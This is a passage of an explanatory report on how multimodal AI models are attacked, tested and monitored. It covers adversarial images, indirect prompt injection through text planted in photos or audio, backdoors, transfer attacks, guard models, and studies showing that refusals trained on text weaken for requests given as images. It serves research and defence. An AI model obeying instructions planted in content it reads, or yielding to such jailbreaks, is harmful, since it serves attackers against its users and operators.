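# The attack surface of large multimodal models, and how they are tested and monitored

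## How a multimodal system works and where an attacker can reach it

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio and video. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are language models that also accept images, and people use them to pull figures out of charts, extract entries from scanned forms, or operate a computer from screenshots. Almost everyone uses such a model through ordinary software that a company has built around it, which fetches files, converts them and carries out the actions the model outputs. An attacker can target the model or any part of this software.

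The US standards agency NIST defines a system's *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. For multimodal models, it is more useful to count only the points where someone outside the system can supply data that changes what it does. The easiest way to find those points is to follow a single file through the system.

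### From photograph to action

Suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt and asks the company's assistant to enter the amount in the expense system. The photograph is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Vision* lists three ways to send an image: embed it in the request, give a web address, or point to a file uploaded earlier. With a web address, the server fetches whatever is there at that moment, and the website's owner controls what that is.

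The system then decodes the compressed file into a grid of pixel values. Decoding software has flaws like any other software, and a malformed file can exploit one before the model processes anything. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its models do not process file names or metadata (information the camera stores with the picture), so words hidden there do not reach the model by this route, though the decoder may still read them.

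Then the software resizes the image. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rules for Claude models, which take an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels. Each patch counts as one token, the unit in which a language model's input is measured, and the standard tier has a limit of 1,568 tokens per image. The receipt photograph would need 69 × 39 = 2,691, so the software shrinks it to 1456 × 819 pixels, which removes about 42% of the pixels. It then adds a blank strip at the bottom to fill out the last row of patches, for a total of 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and different limits. Its GPT-6 Astra model receives a 2048 × 2048 picture as 1600 × 1600 at the "high" detail setting and at full size at the "original" setting. So the image the model reads differs from the one the employee saw, by an amount that depends on the vendor and the settings, and a filter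 that inspected the original file did not inspect the image the model reads.

The resized image goes to the encoder, the part that turns an image or a sound into vectors (lists of numbers) the language model can process. A vision encoder produces a vector for each patch. A projection, which is a further learned step, converts those vectors to the length the language model works with. The serving software then puts them into the sequence of text tokens at the spot where the picture stood in the request; in vLLM's *Multi-Modal Data Processing*, the documentation of one widely used serving program, placeholder tokens in the prompt hold that spot open. From here on, in the words of *The multimodal pipeline*, the documentation of another such program, "the transformer sees one uniform token stream." (The transformer is the neural network at the core of a language model.)

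The employee's request and the words printed on the receipt are now the same kind of input, and the model has only its training to help it decide which to obey. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference on attacks against AI, attributes this problem to generative models combining the channel for data with the channel for instructions.

Finally, the model generates text, which may include a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software executes. In this example, the call adds a row to the expense database. The software feeds the result back to the model, which may then call another tool. A system that loops like this is called an agent.

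Sound is processed much like images. Software decodes the recording to a waveform at the sample rate the model requires, then computes a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. An audio encoder and a projection convert the spectrogram into input for the language model. Video is mostly handled by selecting frames and processing each one as an image, so the model doesn't receive the frames in between.

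### The same path as a formula

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides the model's processing into three steps: encode, fuse and generate.

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i;\ \theta_{E_i})$$

$$Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n;\ \theta_{\text{fuse}})$$

$$Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}};\ \theta_g)$$

*X<sub>i</sub>* is the input from the *i*-th of *n* modalities. For example, *X*<sub>1</sub> could be the employee's typed request and *X*<sub>2</sub> the photograph. *E<sub>i</sub>* is the encoder for that modality, and *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the vectors it produces. The function *f*<sub>fuse</sub> combines all the vectors into one joint representation, *Z*<sub>joint</sub>. In the receipt example, it projects the image vectors and places them among the text tokens. The generator *g*, here the language model, turns the joint representation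 into the output *Y*. Each *θ* stands for the parameters of one part of the system, which are the numbers set during training.

The formula leaves out decoding, resizing and the tool call, which is reasonable when describing a model but a serious omission when describing a system. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between model and system in *SoK*, a review of 229 papers. They classify 42 attacks as aimed at the model and 31 as aimed at what surrounds it, namely the actions an agent takes, its exchanges with other agents, and its stored memory. They argue that an agent can be hijacked even when every component behaves correctly on its own.

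Designs differ in how early they fuse the modalities. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes late fusion, in which engineers attach separately trained encoders to an existing language model, from two designs it calls native. Mid-fusion keeps the encoders but feeds their output to a backbone built to handle all the modalities jointly. Early fusion has no independent encoders. A single operation maps every modality into one shared space, and one transformer learns from all of them. Chameleon and Transfusion, two research models from 2024, use early fusion.

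An outsider therefore can't tell from the word "native" whether a model has a separate vision encoder. Google's *Image understanding* describes Gemini models as "multimodal from the ground up", which could be true with or without one. An and colleagues find that encoder-based designs still dominate image understanding, with Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among their examples. Designers may still move away from separate encoders to improve performance. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), early-fusion models outperformed late-fusion ones across all the models trained, though the gap narrowed as training compute grew.

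For an attacker, the main difference is whether the system reuses an existing vision encoder. Jain and colleagues point out that an encoder trained earlier for another purpose keeps its weaknesses in the new system. If the encoder is public, an attacker can also study it for as long as they like. Early fusion removes this shared component, but data and instructions still mix in a single stream.

### Names for the attacks

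An **adversarial perturbation** is a small change to an image or sound, computed to alter the model's output and often unnoticeable to people. In symbols, the attacker replaces the input *X* with *X* + *δ* and keeps the change within a limit:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here *δ* is the change, *ε* (epsilon) is the largest size allowed, and *p* determines how to measure size. With *p* = ∞, size is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 4, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124, and every pixel in the picture may change by up to 4. With *p* = 0, size is the number of values that change, so a few pixels may change completely.

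*Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful when the output for the altered input differs from the output for the clean one. That test works for a classifier that answers "cat" or "dog", but it is loose for a model that writes sentences, which may word its answer to the same clean picture in two ways. Much of a reported success rate can therefore depend on who or what judges the difference. Jain and colleagues separate untargeted attacks, where any wrong output will do, from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular output.

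The limit *ε* also covers only one family of attacks. Sun and colleagues distinguish perturbations, which add noise, from attacks that change the content itself, for instance by putting written words into a picture. A sentence printed in plain black letters is an enormous change by any measure of size, but that hardly matters to the attacker if no person looks at the picture before the model processes it.

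A **jailbreak** is a user's input that gets a model to produce output its safety training should make it refuse. **Prompt injection** means placing instructions in material the model reads, so that the model serves the author of that material instead of its user or operator. It is direct when the user writes the instructions to override the operator's, and indirect when the instructions are in something the model encounters during a task, such as a web page or a receipt. The categories overlap in practice, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an indirect injection can use jailbreak techniques.

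A **backdoor** is behaviour planted during training that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Attackers can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data, which is a form of data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that backdoors were the only attacks in the literature that needed control of both the training data and the later input. That now looks too strict, because Jain and colleagues describe a backdoor that activates when the conversation turns to a particular subject, so the attacker would not have to insert a trigger or interact with the deployed system at all.

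Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A **white-box** attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a **black-box** attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A **grey-box** attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing only the encoder. Researchers use white-box attacks to find the worst case, and black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a commercial service. Secrecy gives a closed model only partial protection. Jain and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which images computed against other, openly available encoders made Google's Bard assistant describe pictures wrongly. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box. Images or video are involved in 58 of the studies and audio in only 9, so the evidence on audio is much thinner.

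### Who attacks, and who checks

Three kinds of people can reach the expense assistant, and they have little in common.

The user can type and upload anything, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access. Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections arrive through this input, and the operator can respond with measures such as closing the user's account.

The attacker may be a third party who controls something the model will read. The restaurant could print a line of instructions at the foot of its receipts, and the employee would then photograph a receipt and upload it in good faith. Closing the employee's account would punish the victim. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) points out that this attack works even against a model with no connection to the outside world, because an unwitting person uploads the file.

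A supplier of training data, pretrained encoders or other components can plant a backdoor in them long before a user submits an image. Any system built on a compromised component inherits the backdoor.

Defenders use "validation" to mean both pre-release testing and input checking. Pre-release testing measures how well a system withstands attack. The usual result is an attack success rate, which is either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds within a set number of attempts. This rate depends heavily on whether the testers used adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the defence under test, or a fixed list of old ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attackers in published evaluations and then failed against stronger ones. Input checking happens while the system is in use,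 and inspects or alters each file before the model reads it.

Runtime monitoring checks inputs, internal activity, outputs and actions while the system is in use, so it can still catch a suspicious database entry after a photograph has passed every earlier check. Some monitors are guard models, which are separate classifiers that detect whether an input or output breaks a policy. Others are activation monitors, which read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. All such detectors have a false positive rate, the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag. At a rate of 1%, a company that processes a million honest receipts a day would stop 10,000 of them.

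### A short history

Adversarial inputs long predate chat assistants. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks. Indirect prompt injection began with text, and in July 2023 *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* extended it to images and audio, with a picture that made a chatbot talk like Harry Potter and a sound clip that led one to output a phishing message. Other researchers showed that year that an altered image could make an assistant use its tools in ways the user had not requested. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found high success rates for harmful questions delivered as audio, and Gu and colleagues used a single image to compromise a large population of agents. Anthropic and OpenAI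 now both offer agents that work from screenshots, so anything visible on the screen becomes input. By October 2026, injecting instructions through images was so familiar that *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), which uses the method to extract a private document store, claims no novelty for it. The paper observes that the injection filters in practical use examine text but not pixels.

The table sets these attacks along the photograph's path, starting with the training that comes long before it.

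| Stage | What happens | What can enter here | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Encoder and language model learn from collected data | Poisoned examples; backdoors in data or reused components | Supplier |
| Upload or download | The system receives the file or fetches it from an address | Harmful requests in picture or audio form; planted instructions; a file that a website's owner has swapped | User, third party |
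| File decoding | Software unpacks the file into pixels or a waveform | Malformed files that exploit flaws in the decoder | User, third party |
| Resizing | Software shrinks, pads and converts the image | Images that differ, once resized, from the version a person or filter approved | User, third party |
| Encoder | Patches become vectors | Adversarial perturbations; triggers for a backdoor in the encoder | User, third party, supplier |
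| Projection and fusion | Image vectors join the text tokens | Inputs whose vectors resemble those of an unrelated concept; text and pictures that are harmless apart and harmful together | User, third party |
| Text generation | The model writes its answer | Jailbreaks; direct and indirect prompt injection; triggers for a backdoor in the language model | User, third party, supplier |
| Tool call | Software executes the model's request | Injected instructions that become actions; hostile content in a tool's results | User, third party |
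| Memory and other agents | The system stores results and passes them on | False records that steer later decisions; instructions that spread between agents | User, third party |

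## Why more input types and larger models give attackers more room

Someone attacking a text-only model can vary only the words. Each additional input type gives the attacker more to vary and more ways to combine inputs, and it often comes with an encoder that the attacker can download and study. Models also interpret images less reliably than text. It is harder to say whether larger models make this worse, partly because "larger" can refer to a model's parameters, its abilities or the number of input types it accepts.

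### The number of possible inputs

A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so 338,688 values in all. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each one by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. That leaves 17 options per value, slightly fewer near the ends of the scale, and the number of variants is about

$$17^{338{,}688} \approx 10^{416{,}700}$$

For a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number is

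$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

If anything, this comparison favors text, because the second number includes every possible text of that length, even gibberish, while the first includes only near-copies of a single picture. The picture is also the shorter input. A Claude model divides it into 12 × 12 = 144 patches of 28 × 28 pixels, each taking up one token, and 144 tokens of text allow only 10<sup>720</sup> variants.

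These numbers show how many variants an attacker could choose from, but they don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. The vast majority of the image variants are just the original picture with some static on it, and nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of either set. It matters more whether the attacker has an efficient way to search. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) points out that image values are practically continuous, while text is discrete. A white-box attacker can calculate, for all the pixels at once, which small changes push the output in the desired direction. Text can't be adjusted gradually in this way, because there is no way to add a small amount to a word like "invoice".

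Attackers with full access to a model seem able to find an image that jailbreaks it nearly every time. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked 30 open models one at a time and found a jailbreak image for every one. The search took about as long whether or not a model's language component had gone through safety training.

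### Combinations

Text, images, audio and video can be used alone or together in 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 ways: four single modalities, six pairs, four triples and the full set. A fifth modality would bring the total to 31. Testing each of the four modalities separately covers 4 of the 15.

The other 11 matter because parts that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A photograph of somebody's front door is harmless, and so is the message "See you tonight", but if a stranger sends them together, they may be a threat. Separate text and image filters would pass both. Jain and colleagues describe jailbreaks with this structure. They also report that video has got past defences that held for single images, so a defence that works for one modality may not work for a closely related one.

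Few systems need all 15 tests. The expense assistant accepts only typed text and photographs, which makes three subsets. But 15 tests are too few for a system that takes several images per request, or speech in many languages, because each subset then contains many different arrangements.

### Shared encoders and attacks that transfer

Many open multimodal models use the same few vision encoders. The most common starting point is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions and then published. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) lists LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 as users of the same CLIP encoder, while another BLIP-2 version and InstructBLIP share a different one. An attacker who can't see inside a target model might therefore try a transfer attack, which means computing an image against an open model and hoping it also works on the target.

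Images altered to make one model describe or judge them wrongly often mislead other models too. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, the researchers tested captioning models on images they had altered to fool a classifier. With the most effective alteration, the object they had chosen appeared in about 30% of the captions for ordinary photographs and 41% for infrared ones. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested models that grade scientific papers. Figures altered against one model raised the scores given by other models, even though the attacker had no access to those models. Malik and colleagues found that such alterations mainly disrupt the vision encoder, before anything reaches the language model.

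Schaeffer and colleagues, however, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer, even between models with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The exceptions were models with identical starting parameters and overlapping training data. An image computed against one of these models raised the rated harmfulness of the other's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model under attack. Further training of the same model removed most of the effect. The researchers noted that their failure to find transferable jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exist.

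Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation, which starts from a toy case. Imagine two networks that give identical outputs for every input but store the information differently inside. The first computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

where *φ* turns the input *x* into a vector of *H* numbers and *w* is the set of weights that turns this vector into an output. The second network rotates the vector and rotates the weights to match, so the rotation cancels out. An attacker who changes *x* itself does exactly the same damage to both networks, since they are the same function. But suppose the attacker adds a change *δ* to the internal vector. The first network's output moves by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · (*Qδ*), where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the second output is as likely to move the wrong way as the right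 way. For the strongest attack of a given size, the average movement in the second network, as a fraction of that in the first, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With *H* = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures act on a language model much like *δ*. Every model receives the same words, but a picture arrives as vectors that depend on the particular model's encoder and projection. Two models can share an encoder and still have learned different projections, which would explain why the shared encoder made so little difference in the 2024 study. The experiments fit this idea, although real networks aren't rotated copies of each other. Text jailbreaks carried over to new vision-language models, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the model, while image jailbreaks carried over only when the models' internal vectors lined up closely.

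The 2024 result no longer holds as a general rule. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained some transfer, but it was weaker on larger targets and on commercial models. On the commercial models, average success rose from 20% without an attack to 32% with one.

Switching to a hardened encoder, which is trained on altered images, removes one shared weakness but may create another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) swapped the encoder while keeping the language model and projection fixed. Images computed against ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the systems with hardened encoders, but images computed against one hardened encoder transferred better to the others. If most developers adopted similar hardening, attackers could compute their images against a hardened encoder instead.

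None of this applies to words written in a picture. Any model that can read them receives the same message, whatever encoder it uses.

### Perception is the less reliable channel

Models make many mistakes with pictures that nobody has tampered with. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%).

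The 73% needs some care. Pictures accompanied 58% of the questions, so visual errors would have been common even if the models saw as well as they read. The researchers also kept only questions that had already tripped up some model. A fairer comparison is between text questions and picture questions for the same model, and the study has one, using a strict measure of consistency. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model answers each variant six times. The score for a family is the probability that four answers drawn at random for each variant, 16 in all, are all correct:

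$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is the number of correct answers to variant *j*. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores 5/15, or one third. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures. The gap between the two scores was 8 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which ranked below the top nine.

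This measure is closer to an attacker's situation than single-try accuracy, because an attacker can send many pictures and needs the model to fail on only one. Roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, so chance alone doesn't explain the failures. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures. Those 15 must include models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so competing companies' models can share a weakness that appears without anyone computing an attack.

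Longer reasoning does little to help on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. People did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones, while the models did the reverse, so human performance is a poor guide to where models fail. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

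Neither benchmark includes an attacker, so the results show that the channel is unreliable but not that it is insecure. Ordinary errors do make attacks harder to detect, though. If the expense assistant sometimes misreads the total on a clean receipt, a wrong total is weak evidence that someone has tampered with the picture.

### Larger in parameters

More parameters usually make a model more accurate. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open vision-language models from four families, with about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. The largest model in a family was generally at or near the top overall. But in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on narrower subtasks (under 4%), a smaller model clearly beat a larger one from the same family. On reassembling jigsaw images, for example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored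 60%. Some of the 375 results are probably noise, since only about a third passed even an uncorrected significance test. Still, a buyer can't assume that a larger model will do better on every visual task.

Accuracy on clean pictures is only half the question. For resistance to altered ones, the most optimistic result comes from pure vision models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted this line, where *x* is the number of parameters and ASR is the attack success rate in per cent:

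$$\text{ASR} = -13.39 \log_{10}(x) + 141.18$$

Each tenfold increase in size thus cuts the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The line can't continue for long, because it reaches zero at around 35 billion parameters. More importantly, it is based on an average across random perturbations, geometric masks, pasted objects and standard sets of corrupted or stylised pictures. Resisting these is useful, but much easier than resisting an image that an attacker computes against the particular model.

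In studies of text models, the effect of size depends more on how the model is trained and attacked. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing power it takes to train a model until attacks succeed at most 10% of the time. Larger models needed less, relative to the computing power used in their original training. But when the training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a reward model (a model that scores text, which developers use in training). These models had not been trained to resist attacks. The middle size was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack worked better the larger the model was.

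So larger models seem easier to train to resist attacks, but size alone doesn't protect them. Malik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about vision encoders. An encoder's robustness carried over well into a full multimodal model when developers had trained the encoder at large scale on altered images and text together, but large-scale training on images alone was not enough.

Claims that small models are more vulnerable need the same scrutiny. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), a university press release, describes small models as particularly susceptible to altered images. However, the test it reports used BLIP-2, a research model from 2023, and the release does not compare models of different sizes.

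### Larger in ability

A more capable model is often harder to jailbreak, at least for an attacker who stays the same. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers against other language models, all in text. It measured the gap in ability as

$$\delta_{a \to t} = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

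where *a* and *t* are the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. An attacker that scores 80% has a gap of about 0.98 over a target that scores 60%, and no gap at all once the target also reaches 80%. Jailbreak success rose and fell with this gap. The study predicts that human testers will lose effectiveness as models overtake them. Attackers can use the better models too, though, so the gap need not close.

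A model has to read a message disguised in an image before the message can affect it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested planted text in images on four models. Text too small to make out had almost no effect, and heavy blurring and similar damage cut attack success by 34% to 96%. A model that is better at reading small or blurred text loses this accidental protection.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, provide the most direct test. They added misleading text to pictures and asked models whether each picture was real or AI-generated. Three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, were 70%, 74.5% and 84% accurate on clean pictures, averaged over real and generated ones. The larger models also tended to be easier to mislead. Lee and colleagues note that one of the two larger models had the highest attack success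 rate in seven of ten settings, but this is weak evidence, since chance alone would give between six and seven. The sizes of the differences are more convincing, but only for attacks that make real pictures pass as fake. All four attacks did this much better on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the smallest, in one case 90% of the time against 57%. Results were mixed for making fakes pass as real, and the whole comparison used only 200 pictures.

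Reasoning didn't protect the models here either. In 42 of 48 matched comparisons, the attacks succeeded more often with reasoning mode switched on, and in some of their written reasoning the models cited the planted words as evidence for the verdict. But the design of the reasoning process may matter. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded about 30% less often, in relative terms, when models examined pictures by calling explicit image tools than under the other designs tested.

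A model that moderates content can't catch harmful text it fails to read. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) tested 12 models on pictures containing harmful text that people can see but that blends into the scene. In two of the settings, the models' recognition of the text fell by more than 90% on average compared with plain black letters on white. Operators therefore want a moderator to read all the text in a picture. But when the same model is also an assistant, better reading adds to the risk that it will obey instructions it was only meant to read.

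Newer commercial models have not become consistently more or less secure. In tests with *PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of multimodal attacks, two recent commercial models resisted the attack that worked best against the other models but were particularly vulnerable to a different one. *Beyond Text* (2025) found some newer models more vulnerable than their predecessors. A single average attack success rate would hide both results.

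### Larger in input types

Each added modality clearly increases the number of possible inputs, but few studies have measured the effect on model behavior. An ideal experiment would hold the model and the request fixed and change only whether another modality is present. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes close. It tested 17 open models on the same requests with and without an attached picture. The picture was either blank or an ordinary photograph, and it never contained the request. Even a blank picture shifted the point at which models refuse. The study counts two kinds of error: harmful requests that a model answers only when a picture is attached, and harmless requests that it refuses only when a picture is attached.

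Most of what researchers know about added modalities concerns images. Of the 65 studies in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 58 involve images or video, though only 4 specifically target video. Nine involve audio, and at least two of those also use images or video. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English, so the true totals are certainly higher, but that limit doesn't easily explain so large an imbalance. Few attacks on audio are known, perhaps only because few researchers have looked for them.

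## Whether safety training on text carries over to images and sound

Developers mostly use written examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests. If those refusals don't carry over to the same requests in images or speech, an attacker only has to change the format. Researchers call this the cross-modality alignment gap, and they disagree about how large it is. In one test of Claude Haiku 4.5, the image form of an attack succeeded nearly four times as often as the text form, but in another test, the image form succeeded only about a third as often as the text form.

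### Why refusals might not carry over

The simplest explanation is a shortage of training data. Harmful images and videos are much harder to collect than harmful text, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Most multimodal models therefore inherit their refusals from the language model inside them and get little safety training of their own.

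The training that adds a new modality may also weaken a model's existing refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that three kinds of audio model refused less often after further training on entirely harmless recordings, although they still recognised harmful content.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) suggests a third explanation. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the meaning of a picture may emerge only after the layers that determine whether the model refuses. In the paper's tests on open Qwen models, the internal signal for refusal stayed weak on attack images, while words for the harmful subject were already likely in the later layers. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it is thin because the two observations come from models of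 different sizes. The refusal signal also weakened when the attack was in text, so the problem may not be specific to pictures.

### Plain requests, shown and spoken

The clearest evidence of a gap between text and images comes from undisguised requests. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 requests, each in a text-only version and a version that combines text with a picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused 83% of the harmful requests in text and 57% with a picture. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 69% in text and 47% with a picture. For four open models, the refusal rate was on average about 32 percentage points lower with a picture.

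Zhang and colleagues checked whether the drop occurred because the picture versions were vaguer. They had two models compare the intent of the paired versions, and both classified at least 97% of the harmful pairs as matching. When the open models didn't refuse, on average 92% of their answers dealt with the harmful request at least in part, so the models had usually interpreted it correctly.

The researchers then looked for the refusal mechanism inside the open models. They computed a direction

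$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\|\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

where *μ*<sub>refused</sub> is the average internal vector, at one layer, for harmful written requests that the model refused, and *μ*<sub>safe</sub> is the average for harmless written requests. When they pushed the vectors of harmless picture requests far enough in this direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. An equally strong push in the opposite direction or an unrelated one produced refusals at most 18% of the time. The mechanism learned from text therefore still works when a picture is present, but harmful requests often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests lay beyond the refusal threshold, compared with 43% of those with pictures.

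D'Incà and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by strengthening the signal learned from text while models processed pictures and video. With no further training, this raised the share of harmful images that Qwen3-VL refused to describe from 14% to 79%, and its refusal rate on a set of video jailbreaks from 29% to 88%.

For speech, by contrast, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as often when they heard them as when they read them. They failed when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk, as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child if asked directly, and they answered suitably when the transcript included this information. But from the audio alone, they often gave the child the same answer they would give an adult, even after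 a general reminder that voices and background sounds might matter.

One reason for the good result on spoken words may be that audio models rely on the language model's refusal mechanism. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) measured how strongly five models lean towards opening an answer with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". In Qwen2.5-Omni, this score fell by 7.10 when the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests was removed from a middle layer of the language model, but by only 0.013 when it was removed at the point where audio enters. On speech, a signal learned from text had 99% of the effect of one learned from speech. Part of the 7.10 drop reflects phrasing, because the harmless requests used for comparison followed templates. With naturally worded ones, the drop was 1.79. A lower score also didn't always change what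 a model wrote, and Foo and Lee don't claim to have found where the model computes a refusal.

### Matched attacks on six models

Azulay and colleagues compared image and text versions of jailbreaks, using up to 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The table gives the success rates in per cent, first for text and then for images. Pairs B and C share a text version.

| Model | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Pair D |
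|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 → 40.9 | 8.1 → 4.1 | 8.1 → 12.9 | 39.6 → 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 16.9 → 11.5 | 16.9 → 14.4 | 24.5 → 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 32.8 | 67.9 → 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 → 14.5 | 19.0 → 45.6 | 19.0 → 48.6 | no text result → 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 → 86.2 | 29.5 → 35.6 | 29.5 → 51.5 | 51.6 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 → 87.4 | 39.0 → 41.1 | 39.0 → 58.1 | 62.3 → 38.4 |

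For pairs A to C, an attack counts as successful if at least one of five attempts works, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt. With a single attempt, 15.1% of the image attacks in pair A and 4.4% of the text attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Three language models rated every response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, and only full compliance counted as success. The majority decided the rating, and ties went to the lowest one, so the success rates should err on the low side. The judges agreed unanimously on 84% of 3,975 responses. Only 24 of the 624 disagreements were between refusal and full compliance, but 221 were between misunderstanding and full compliance, a distinction that directly affects the success rate. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models under test.

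The models did better on images in 11 of the 23 comparisons that have both numbers, so they were not consistently weaker on images. Some of the differences are also tiny. For GPT-5.2 in pair A, the rates of 8.2% and 5.7% represent 13 requests and 9. The difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 is much larger, 65 requests against 17, and nearly half of it comes from requests about cybercrime.

A low attack success rate can reflect misunderstanding rather than caution. In pair D, Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood 60% of the image attacks on average, compared with 25% of the text ones, and it refused the image attacks less often. Misunderstandings also held down the success rate in pair A. Across all attempts, the model's refusals fell from 95% with text to 46% with images, but full compliance rose only from 4% to 13.5%, because misunderstandings rose from under 1% to 37%. Azulay and colleagues warn that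 such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures. Checking the model's answers avoids part of this problem, and a small guard model that read only the output flagged most of the successful image attacks in pair A.

### Wording, pictures and format

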